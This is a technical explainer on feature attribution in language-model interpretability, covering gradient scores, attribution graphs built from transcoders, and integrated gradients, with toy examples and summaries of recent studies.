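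Activation alone is no better a guide to a feature's effect on the output. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues tested 39 features that a statistical method had selected using their activations and outputs across many prompts. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it removed a vector four times as long as the one removed by ablating the 23rd-ranked feature. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. Edit times gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact to illustrate the mismatch, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

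The same two factors appear when the question is how an outside change reaches the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how Gemma 3 27B can sometimes report that researchers have added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to its residual stream. If s is the strength of the added vector and A is a feature's activation, the feature's share of the effect on F is

(∂F/∂A) × (∂A/∂s)

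The second factor, which replaces a_i − a_i' in the ordinary score, measures how strongly the feature responds to the vector. The features that respond most only partly overlap with those that most influence the output. Later layers may filter out the contribution of a feature that responds strongly, and a feature that strongly influences the output may not respond at all. The researchers saw this mismatch with a vector they had trained to make the model's reports more accurate. The SAE features closest to the vector were for function words and punctuation-like delimiters, while the logit lens linked the vector to "yes".

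### Which scores can be added together

The location of features in the model determines whether adding their scores is meaningful, for example to say that features about California account for half of the logit.

In the toy network, the score of a is 3.2. The score of b is its activation times its own gradient, 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The two scores sum to 4.7, but the logit is only 1.7. Part of the excess is the overestimate described above. The rest is double counting, because 3.0 of a's score comes from the path through b, which b's own score counts again.

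*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* states that a sum of attributions is legitimate when it is taken over a complete cut, which is a set of internal variables that all influence from the source to the target passes through, with no variable downstream of another. In the toy network, a forms a complete cut by itself. The unit b doesn't, because the direct route from a to the logit bypasses it. Nor do a and b together, because b is downstream of a.

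In a transformer, the SAE features of the residual stream at one layer form a complete cut if one includes every token and the reconstruction errors. With only the last token, the sum misses information that attention in later layers can bring in from earlier tokens. Without the errors, it misses the influence of whatever the SAE failed to capture. Features of a single MLP's output do not form a complete cut, because most of the information bypasses them through the residual stream.

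The error term also makes the arithmetic exact. At each token, the difference between the actual and the reference state is

h − h' = Σ (a_i − a_i') d_i + (ε − ε')

Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇_h F and adding over tokens gives

Σ_tokens (h − h') · ∇_h F = Σ_tokens [ Σ_i attribution of feature i + (ε − ε') · ∇_h F ]

The left side doesn't depend on the dictionary. A better or larger SAE divides the same total differently, ideally with less of it in the error. Marks and colleagues noticed that the errors in their circuits accounted for a smaller share of the effect when the SAEs seemed better, and they suggest that this share could measure SAE quality.

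The total on the left is still a linear estimate of the change in F and may be far from the real change. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, tested this estimate in image-recognition networks. For 20 random logits, they multiplied each activation in a layer by its gradient, added the results, and compared the sum with the logit across the ImageNet validation images. The correlation was close to perfect for most layers, worse for very early layers, and much worse for the pixels. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside some of these networks, also weakened the correlation.

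Transformers also normalise, which can make the total useless. Doubling the final residual stream leaves the logits unchanged because the model rescales the vector before the unembedding. The gradient in the direction of the state is therefore zero. With an all-zero state as the reference, the scores of a cut after the last layer, including the fixed offset b, sum to almost exactly zero however large the logit is. Direct logit attribution avoids this by holding the normalisation constant. Nanda also suspects that normalisation causes much of the trouble with whole residual-stream vectors. Scores for single features are less affected because removing one feature hardly changes the length of the state.

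Adding scores across layers can inflate a total much more than in the toy network. In a LessWrong post on GPT-2 Small, David describes features that pass on their own meaning from layer to layer. On the prompt "Copyright (C", a feature for words starting with C recurs along the residual stream. If such a feature appears at ten layers and each copy depends on the one before, each copy's score includes nearly the same influence on the output, so the sum counts that influence about ten times. The same problem affects connections between features. If feature A affects feature C both directly and through feature B, one has to subtract the effect through B to isolate the direct connection.

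Scores are still comparable across layers, because each score estimates the effect of ablating its feature alone. A feature at layer 5 can therefore fairly rank above one at layer 20.

Taking absolute values also invalidates the sum, though researchers often have good reasons to do it. One measure of importance in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) multiplies each activation by the gradient of the loss, takes the absolute value and adds the results over tokens. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a component's helpful effects on some prompts don't cancel its harmful effects on others. Both methods are suitable for ranking, but they can't measure how much of a logit a group of features explains, because positive and negative contributions no longer offset each other.

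### Which output to explain

Computing the score requires a single target number, and several numbers could represent the model's answer. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement among researchers on such choices for activation patching, and attribution requires the same choices.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer is A. Feature X raises all three logits by 2. Feature Y raises A and B by 1 and lowers C by 1, as a feature for a general category of answer might. Feature Z only lowers B, by 1. To first order, their scores are:

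| Feature | Logit of A | Logit of A minus logit of B | Log-probability of A | Probability of A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The logit puts X first and Z last, and the log-probability reverses the order. X tops the first column although it changes no probability.

The log-probability avoids this by subtracting the average effect on all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The result therefore also depends on competing tokens. Nanda gives the example of a model that is almost certain of "Rome". Removing a feature that promotes "Rome" will greatly raise the log-probability of "Paris", even if the feature has nothing to do with Paris. He suggests comparing "Paris" with another city, such as "Berlin".

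The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the normalising term is the same for both and cancels. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, which helps a linear approximation. However, it hides features that support both tokens equally, as with Sacramento and Albany.

The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, and it becomes very small when the model is nearly certain. In a choice between two tokens, the probability changes by 0.25 per unit of logit difference when the model is at 50%, and by about 0.01 when it is at 99%. An average over many prompts therefore mostly reflects the prompts where the model was unsure.

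*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice of target matters in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks. The study used integrated gradients to score prompt tokens, not internal features, on 120 factual questions. The target was the logit, the log-probability or the probability of each token the model produced.

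| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Roughly half of the five most important tokens changed with the target. Some of the disagreement may be numerical, since Nguyen also found integrated gradients unstable on this model when the choice of experts varied during the calculation.

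The lowest correlation is between log-probability and probability. With gradient times activation on a single prediction, their scores would differ only by a constant factor, the token's probability, so they would rank everything identically, as in the last two columns of the feature table. Integrated gradients can produce different rankings because they combine gradients from many points between the baseline and the actual input, and the probability is different at each point. Averaging feature scores over prompts can also make the two rankings differ, because the model's confidence varies from prompt to prompt.

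## Attribution graphs: adding up influence path by path

A single gradient gives the sum over all paths from a feature to a logit, but not how much each path contributes. A score of 1.5 could come from the direct path, or from paths through one later feature or fifty. An attribution graph keeps the paths separate. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its edges are their direct effects on each other and on the logits. A feature's total influence is the sum over all paths from it to the output.

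Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released an open-source version, *circuit-tracer* (2025), that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Building the graph

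The effect of one feature on another normally depends on what else is active, because attention and MLPs respond nonlinearly. The method removes this dependence for one prompt at a time, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and rewrite each MLP's output as a sum of transcoder features plus the reconstruction error.
2. Freeze each head's attention weights, and the number each normalisation step divides by, at their values from that run.
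3. Stop gradients at the MLP outputs, so that no influence can pass through an intermediate feature.
4. Start a backward pass at the input of each target node and multiply the gradient at every earlier node by what that node wrote. The result is the edge between the two.

Because the error terms correct every discrepancy, the rewritten model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. Changing a feature can make the two models diverge.

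In symbols,

edge from s to t = a_s × weight(s → t)

The weight is the decoder-encoder dot product described earlier, plus a similar term for every route through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from constants. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Embeddings and errors have no incoming edges.

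Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also work. With either kind, each target needs its own backward pass, so a graph takes much more compute than a gradient score. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. Computing one graph took seconds for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

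Step 3 separates direct gradients from indirect ones. If gradients could flow through later features, the same backward pass would return the total derivative. Let W be the matrix of weights, where W_ts is the weight from s to t. A small change in an active feature's input changes its activation by the same amount, so

total derivative = W + W² + W³ + …

W contains the direct effects, W² the effects through one intermediate feature, W³ those through two, and so on. The sum of these terms is the gradient from the previous section, except that it is computed on the frozen model. It therefore leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

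### From edges to influence

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by a different sum, which ignores signs. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of all the absolute edges into the same target. The result, A_ts, is the share of t's input that comes from s, and the shares for each target add up to 1. They then compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entry of A² for s and t sums all two-step paths between them, each weighted by the product of its two shares. A³ does the same for three-step paths. B therefore covers paths of every length, and its row for a logit gives each node's influence on that logit. If the graph includes several logits, the method averages their rows, weighted by token probability.

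An infinite series of matrices need not converge, but this one stops. Every edge runs from an earlier point in the computation to a later one, so the graph has no cycles and its paths have a maximum length. If the longest path has K edges, then A to the power K + 1 is zero, and

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + A^K) = I − A^(K+1) = I

The inverse is therefore exactly equal to a finite sum.

Each score is a fraction of the total influence on a logit, not an amount in logit units. When the logit is traced back through the graph, the scores of the nodes with no inputs, which are the embeddings and errors, sum to exactly 1. The same influence passes through many features on the way, so adding feature scores across layers double-counts it, as it does with gradient scores.

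Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers use the influence scores to prune it. Hanna and Ameisen ranked the nodes by influence and kept the top ones that together made up 80% of the total influence. They scored each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, then kept the top edges that made up 98% of the total score. With these thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduced the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

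Pruning to 80% doesn't preserve 80% of the logit. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure what remains after pruning. The score is roughly the proportion of the important nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph, with errors counted as missing. For a prompt about an acronym, a 95% pruning threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, and an 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

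### A feature with influence but no effect

Because it ignores signs, graph influence can be large for a feature that does nothing to the output. Take a network with

b = ReLU(a)

logit = a − b

and let a = 1. The direct path from a raises the logit by 1 and the path through b lowers it by 1. For any positive a the logit is zero, so the gradient with respect to a is zero. Integrated gradients average that zero slope and also give zero. Setting a to 0 leaves the logit at zero, so ablation agrees.

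In the graph, the logit has two incoming edges, 1 from a and −1 from b. Without their signs they get a share of 0.5 each. All of b's input comes from a, so that share is 1. The influence of a is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

This is the highest possible score, but a network's only source always scores 1. It therefore helps to add a second source. Let c be another feature with an activation of 1, and let the logit be a − b + 0.5c.

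| Feature | Gradient × activation | Ablation effect | Graph influence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Feature a ranks first by influence, although it is the only feature whose removal leaves the logit unchanged. Partial cancellation inflates the score in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero before dividing. In this network, the influence would then be about 0.67 for feature a and about 0.33 for feature c, so the ranking would be no better.

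The two kinds of score match the two meanings of "this feature drives downstream computation" given earlier. The graph shows that a drives b, and the gradient shows that a does not drive the logit. The signed score is the right one for finding which features account for the answer. But an explanation of how the network works needs to include a, because without it b would have no visible cause, and because a would start to affect the logit if anything switched b off.

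Influence still helps predict the effects of ablation. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the logit did, and both did better than the feature's activation. Like influence, KL divergence has no sign, so ignoring direction didn't count against influence in this test. Influence between pairs of features also predicted how much ablating one would change the other, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

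### What separate paths can reveal

Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to test whether a model chooses a word before writing it. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, they found that features for "accountant" were already active at "is" and influenced "an" through features that promote the articles. Ablating such planning features made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct, but barely affected "a", the more common article.

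A gradient score could have flagged the "accountant" features, but it couldn't have shown whether they acted through the article features or pushed directly towards "an" because their decoder directions aligned with that token. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. Ablation then did less damage, and boosting the planning features, which had helped substantially before, lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the planning features' effect was therefore indirect.

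Attribution graphs can also isolate what changes when developers train a model further. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to reason at length before answering. At each layer they trained a small transcoder T to fill the gap between the two models' MLPs:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

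This adapter has about 229,000 features over 28 layers, and each represents something the extra training changed. Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activates them. It classified 48% as general language, 37% as technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% as reasoning behaviour. They take this as a rough sign that the training mostly added domain knowledge. But the sorting is based on what activates a feature, so it doesn't measure how much each group contributes to the adapted model's answers.

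Hu and colleagues did measure the contribution for one behaviour. Words such as "Wait" often interrupt a reasoning model's output. In one example, the model had just reached the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph for that word. Unlike in the procedure above, an edge in their graphs can contain indirect effects, because the edges also pass through the base model's MLPs.

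The largest contributions came from features that directly promote words of hesitation. These received input from the token embeddings and from features that fire on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. The proposed answer, 70, contributed nothing meaningful, and no features seemed to check the result or express doubt. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar.

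To test this account, Hu and colleagues selected all 4,812 of the adapter's hesitation features, which had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among their top ten promoted tokens, and all 811 of its template features, which fired mainly at a fixed position in the prompt's formatting. Together they make up 2.4% of the adapter. The researchers removed these features from the full adapter to see whether they were necessary, and added them to a hybrid model to see whether they were sufficient. The hybrid has the reasoning model's attention and embeddings but the base model's MLPs, and it hardly ever hesitates.

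| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Adapter without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid model | near 0 |
| Hybrid plus template features | about 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features | about 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both groups | 8.2 |

Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that features chosen for promoting "wait" are necessary for it. The sufficiency test is more informative. Adding either the template features or the hesitation features alone has little effect, but adding both makes the hybrid output "wait" more often than the full adapter does. Testing only one group at a time would have made the template features look incidental. The idea of testing them together came from the graph's edges from template features to hesitation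 features.

Removing both groups also cut the average response from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

### What freezing attention hides

The graph holds attention constant, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Their interventions usually held attention constant too, so these tests couldn't detect the effects the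 graphs omitted.

Gradient scores include changes in attention, but they provide only a total. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of the reading token's query and the other token's key. Writing each token's state as a sum of SAE features gives

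attention score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_i · M d_j) + terms for offsets and errors

Here i and j index the features at the reading token and the other token, and the matrix M combines the head's query and key weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which identifies the heads that need explaining.

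For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. Weakening those features on B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. A second example shows what the original graphs could miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, generic features on "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, so those inputs didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't.

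The extension by Kamath and colleagues places SAE features at every layer of the residual stream to prevent the number of routes through successive heads from growing exponentially. Edges then have to pass through the real MLPs, so they are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The method also explains a head's score for one token at a time, but the softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to one word mainly because another word scored low, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand.

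### Influence that comes from errors

An error node is a fixed vector with no inputs, so every path that reaches one ends there unexplained. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user writes a request for malware in scrambled capital letters and Claude refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Errors also distort the scores of ordinary features. If a feature changes a later MLP's output in a way that the transcoder fails to capture, the graph puts that part of the output into the error term and treats it as a constant, so the feature's score leaves out this effect. A gradient taken through the real MLP would include it.

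The graph does at least show how large the problem is. All the influence on a logit comes from embeddings and errors, so the embeddings' share measures how much of the explanation traces back to the prompt. For one example prompt, this share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. A low share is a reason not to trust the ranking, but the paths can still be wrong when the share is high.

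### Transcoders that skip steps

A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations perfectly while computing them differently. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this because their features can write to many layers. Suppose a model gets from "Lyon" to "France" in an early layer and from "France" to "Paris" in a later one. A single "Lyon" feature could write "France" into the early layer's output and "Paris" into the later one's. Every activation would be correct, but the graph would show "Lyon" leading straight to "Paris". It would have no separate "France" feature to score, even if erasing "France" from the real model would change its answer.

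Training encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of 2, while four separate features would have lengths that add up to 4. At equal, low activations, the penalty for one feature is therefore about half the penalty for four. Using one feature is helpful when successive layers only strengthen the same concept, but misleading when a middle layer computes something new.

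Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of their own. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph did not. If the model does use this reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

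The researchers therefore test each proposed mechanism by changing features in the original model. In their case studies, the effects generally went in the direction the graph predicted. These tests are fairly lenient, since the researchers usually change whole groups of features, often strongly, and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. With attention frozen, changing a feature is also almost certain to change the features it connects to directly, because fixed weights determine the result, so only the indirect effects further along a path could show that the graph is wrong.

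A stricter test is to make the same small change in the original model and the rewritten one, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. The differences grew substantially over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so they don't fully solve the problem, though they can show intermediate steps that cross-layer transcoders merge.

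*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) traces the problem to the transcoder itself, which replaces part of the network with a different kind of function. The paper instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. Training aims to make only a few pieces necessary on any given input, so that removing the others doesn't disturb the output, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination.

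The pieces can serve as the nodes of an attribution graph. The method treats attention matrices like any others, so it can also describe computations spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that explaining an attribution graph isn't the same as explaining the network's computation. They have applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

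## Integrated gradients applied to internal features

The gradient score assumes that the slope stays the same from the actual activations to the reference value, or baseline. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this assumption by averaging the slope at many points between the two. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to find which pixels of an image or words of a sentence led to a network's prediction. Researchers have since applied it to neurons and SAE features inside the network.

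### The formula

Let a be the list of activations to score and a' the baseline, with one entry for each feature. Then

IG of feature i = (a_i − a_i') × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_i at the point a' + α(a − a')) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point a' + α(a − a') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations. The integral is the average slope along this line, whereas the gradient score uses only the slope at α = 1.

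In the toy network with a direct effect of 0.2, the slope is 0.2 up to a = 0.5 and 3.2 after that. Each slope covers half the path, so the average is 1.7. The activation changes by 1, so IG gives 1.7, which equals the ablation effect.

For SAE features, the slope at every point is d_i · ∇_h F, so the formula becomes

IG of feature i = (a_i − a_i') × d_i · (average of ∇_h F along the path)

One average gradient per token therefore serves the whole dictionary, and the number of features hardly affects the cost.

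### Completeness, sensitivity and other properties

Sundararajan and colleagues thought that experiments alone couldn't show whether an attribution method was good. If removing the highest-scoring pixels barely changes a prediction, the method may be wrong, or the network may behave oddly on a damaged image. They therefore listed properties that any reasonable method should have and looked for a method that had them.

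One of these properties is completeness:

Σ_i IG of feature i = F(a) − F(a')

The IG scores sum to the total change in F because of the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σ_i (a_i − a_i') × ∂F/∂a_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, and integrating each term separately gives the IG scores. The proof requires F to be continuous, and differentiable at almost every point. The sum must include everything that changes along the path, so if the SAE's reconstruction error changes, it needs its own score.

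Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients can violate this requirement, using the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient score is zero. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, then multiplies by 2, which gives a score of 1, equal to the change in output.

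A method should also give a score of zero to any variable that the function doesn't depend on. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this requirement "dummy". Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs to equal the same weighted sum of each output's scores. Researchers can therefore compute IG for two logits and subtract one set of scores from the other to get the scores for the logit difference.

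Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attribution scores. It guarantees less for internal features than for inputs, because the relevant function runs only from the chosen layer to the output. The later layers can differ without affecting the scores, as long as they compute the same function. Two models that give identical outputs for every prompt may still have different features at the chosen layer.

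### Replacing the integral with a sum

In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the slope at m evenly spaced points:

IG of feature i ≈ (a_i − a_i') × (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} (∂F/∂a_i at the point a' + (k/m)(a − a'))

This is a right-endpoint sum, because it includes the actual activations but not the baseline. With five steps, the toy network gives

| Activation a | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
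|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slope of the logit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The average slope at the five points is 2.0, so the estimate is 2.0, while the exact value is 1.7. The estimate is too high because three of the five points are above the kink at 0.5, although only half the path is. Using the left ends of the steps, from 0 to 0.8, gives 1.4, and the average of the two estimates happens to equal the exact value here. With 21 steps, the right-endpoint sum gives 1.77. With one step, it gives 3.2, because a one-step sum is the gradient score.

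Completeness makes it possible to check the approximation without knowing the true scores. The scores should add up to F(a) − F(a'), so if their total is too far off, the number of steps should be increased. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. A correct total doesn't prove that the individual scores are right, since errors in different features can cancel.

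### Moving one feature or all of them

Suppose that only feature i moves along the path, while all the others stay at their actual values. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

(a_i − a_i') × (average slope) = F(a) − F(a with a_i set to a_i')

The right side is the ablation effect. IG matched ablation in the toy network because the network has only one feature to move. There is no reason to use IG this way in practice, since one extra forward pass measures the ablation effect exactly, while IG needs many gradient computations to approximate it.

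When all the features move together, IG divides up effects that depend on several features at once, and its scores generally differ from the ablation effects. Two small functions illustrate this, both with activations a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero for each feature.

The function max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) is an "and" of the two features. Its output is 1 when both are present, and removing either one lowers it to 0. The function min(1, a₁ + a₂) is an "or". Its output is also 1 when both are present, but removing one leaves it at 1 because either feature alone is enough.

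| Measure | "And": max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) | "Or": min(1, a₁ + a₂) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient times activation | 1 each | 0 each |
| Ablating one feature | 1 each | 0 each |
| Adding one feature to the baseline | 0 each | 1 each |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Total change in the output | 1 | 1 |

Along the IG path, both activations equal α. In the "and" function, the slope for each feature is 0 until α reaches 1/2 and 1 after that. In the "or" function, the slope is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 1/2 for each feature in both functions.

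Ablation is the right way to predict the effect of removing one feature while leaving everything else alone. The gradient approximates this effect, and in these two functions it matches it exactly. But ablation effects aren't shares of the output, because they add up to 2 in the first function and 0 in the second, while the total is 1 in both. IG is the right measure for dividing the total among the features.

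IG is also better than gradients or single ablations at finding features that back each other up. In the "or" function, either of those methods would classify both features as incidental, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. IG gives each feature a score of 1/2, so both would at least appear on a shortlist.

However, IG gives two features the same scores whether both are necessary or either is enough. Telling these cases apart requires ablating the features separately and together. IG is also a poor guide to steering from the current state. Raising a₁ from 1 to 1.1 increases the "and" output by 0.1 and doesn't change the "or" output, as the gradient predicts.

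### Other paths from the baseline

The straight line is only one path from the baseline to the actual activations. Completeness holds for any smooth path, but different paths can divide the total differently. Suppose a₁ in the "and" function goes from 0 to 1 before a₂ starts to change. The output stays at 0 while a₁ changes and then rises to 1 as a₂ changes, so a₂ gets all the credit. If a₂ changes first, a₁ gets all the credit.

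Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only single path that always gives interchangeable features the same score. Two features are interchangeable here if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have the same activation and baseline. The earlier Aumann–Shapley method in economics uses the same calculation to divide a project's cost among its participants.

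IG is not the only method with these properties, because averages over several paths can satisfy them too. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features on one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. Like IG, it gives 1/2 to each feature in both functions above. But the two methods give different results for min(a₁, a₂) when a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3 and the baseline is zero. Along the straight line, a₁ is always the smaller of the two, so IG gives it the whole output of 1 and gives a₂ nothing. Shapley–Shubik gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective, but IG needs far less computation. With 300 active features, Shapley–Shubik averages over 300! orders, and each order takes about 300 runs of the model.

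They also suspect that Shapley–Shubik would produce misleading scores by mixing parts of the input and the baseline in ways that never occurred in training. The straight line has a similar problem inside a language model. Halfway along it, every feature has half its usual activation, which may not happen in any real text. With a JumpReLU SAE, the path also includes activations that the SAE can't produce, because each feature is either zero or above a threshold.

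### Zero and mean baselines

For images and text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. For text, they set the word embeddings to zero. This input isn't valid, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms.

Zero seems a natural baseline for an SAE feature because it means the feature is off. But setting every feature to zero at once removes everything the dictionary captures, leaving only the fixed offset and, if one holds it constant, the reconstruction error. The model has probably never processed such a state. The alternative is to set each feature to its average over a dataset. Since the decoder is linear, these averages decode to the model's average reconstructed state. This is more typical than the all-zero state, although no real text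 has thousands of features all slightly active.

The two baselines also measure different things. Suppose that the toy feature has an average activation of 0.6, which gives a logit of 0.42.

| Activation on this prompt | IG with a zero baseline | IG with a mean baseline |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.42 |

As with ablation, the zero baseline measures the effect of the feature's presence, while the mean baseline measures the effect of its variation between prompts. A zero baseline is therefore suited to listing everything that supports the answer, and a mean baseline to explaining why this prompt got a different answer from others. A mean baseline also gives scores to inactive features, such as the one in the last row, whose absence makes the logit 0.42 lower than usual.

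The baseline should also match the ablation used to check the scores. Integrated gradients scores computed from a zero baseline may disagree with the effects of mean ablation, even if both are calculated correctly.

If the baseline is an all-zero state, normalisation after the last layer causes the same problem for IG as for the gradient score. Almost all the change in the logits happens in a tiny stretch of the path next to zero. Evenly spaced steps will miss that stretch, so the scores will again sum to about zero. The completeness check would reveal this error. A mean baseline avoids it because the path no longer runs straight out from zero.

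### From inputs to hidden units

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG from a network's inputs to its hidden units. They didn't move the hidden units in a straight line. They moved the input from its baseline to its actual value, as in ordinary IG, and measured how much of the change in the output passed through each unit. They called this quantity conductance. Written for a hidden unit y, it is

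conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output, as long as no influence bypasses the layer. In the toy network, the output changes by 1.7. The conductance of b accounts for 1.5 of this, and the other 0.2 bypasses b through the direct route from a. The IG score of a is 1.7 because it includes both routes, so adding scores from different layers still counts the same influence twice.

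*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that conductance equals IG along the curved path that the hidden units take as the input changes. Conductance and straight-line IG on a hidden layer therefore differ only in their paths. For example, suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute y₁ = x and y₂ = x², and the output is y₁ × y₂. On a straight line between the hidden states, each unit gets an attribution of 1/2. On the curved path, y₁ gets 1/3 and y₂ gets 2/3, because most of the increase in y₂ happens when y₁ is already large.

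This proof also made conductance easier to compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues had needed custom gradient operations that ran slowly, so they tested only 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues replaced these with an ordinary gradient at each step, multiplied by the unit's change in activation since the previous step:

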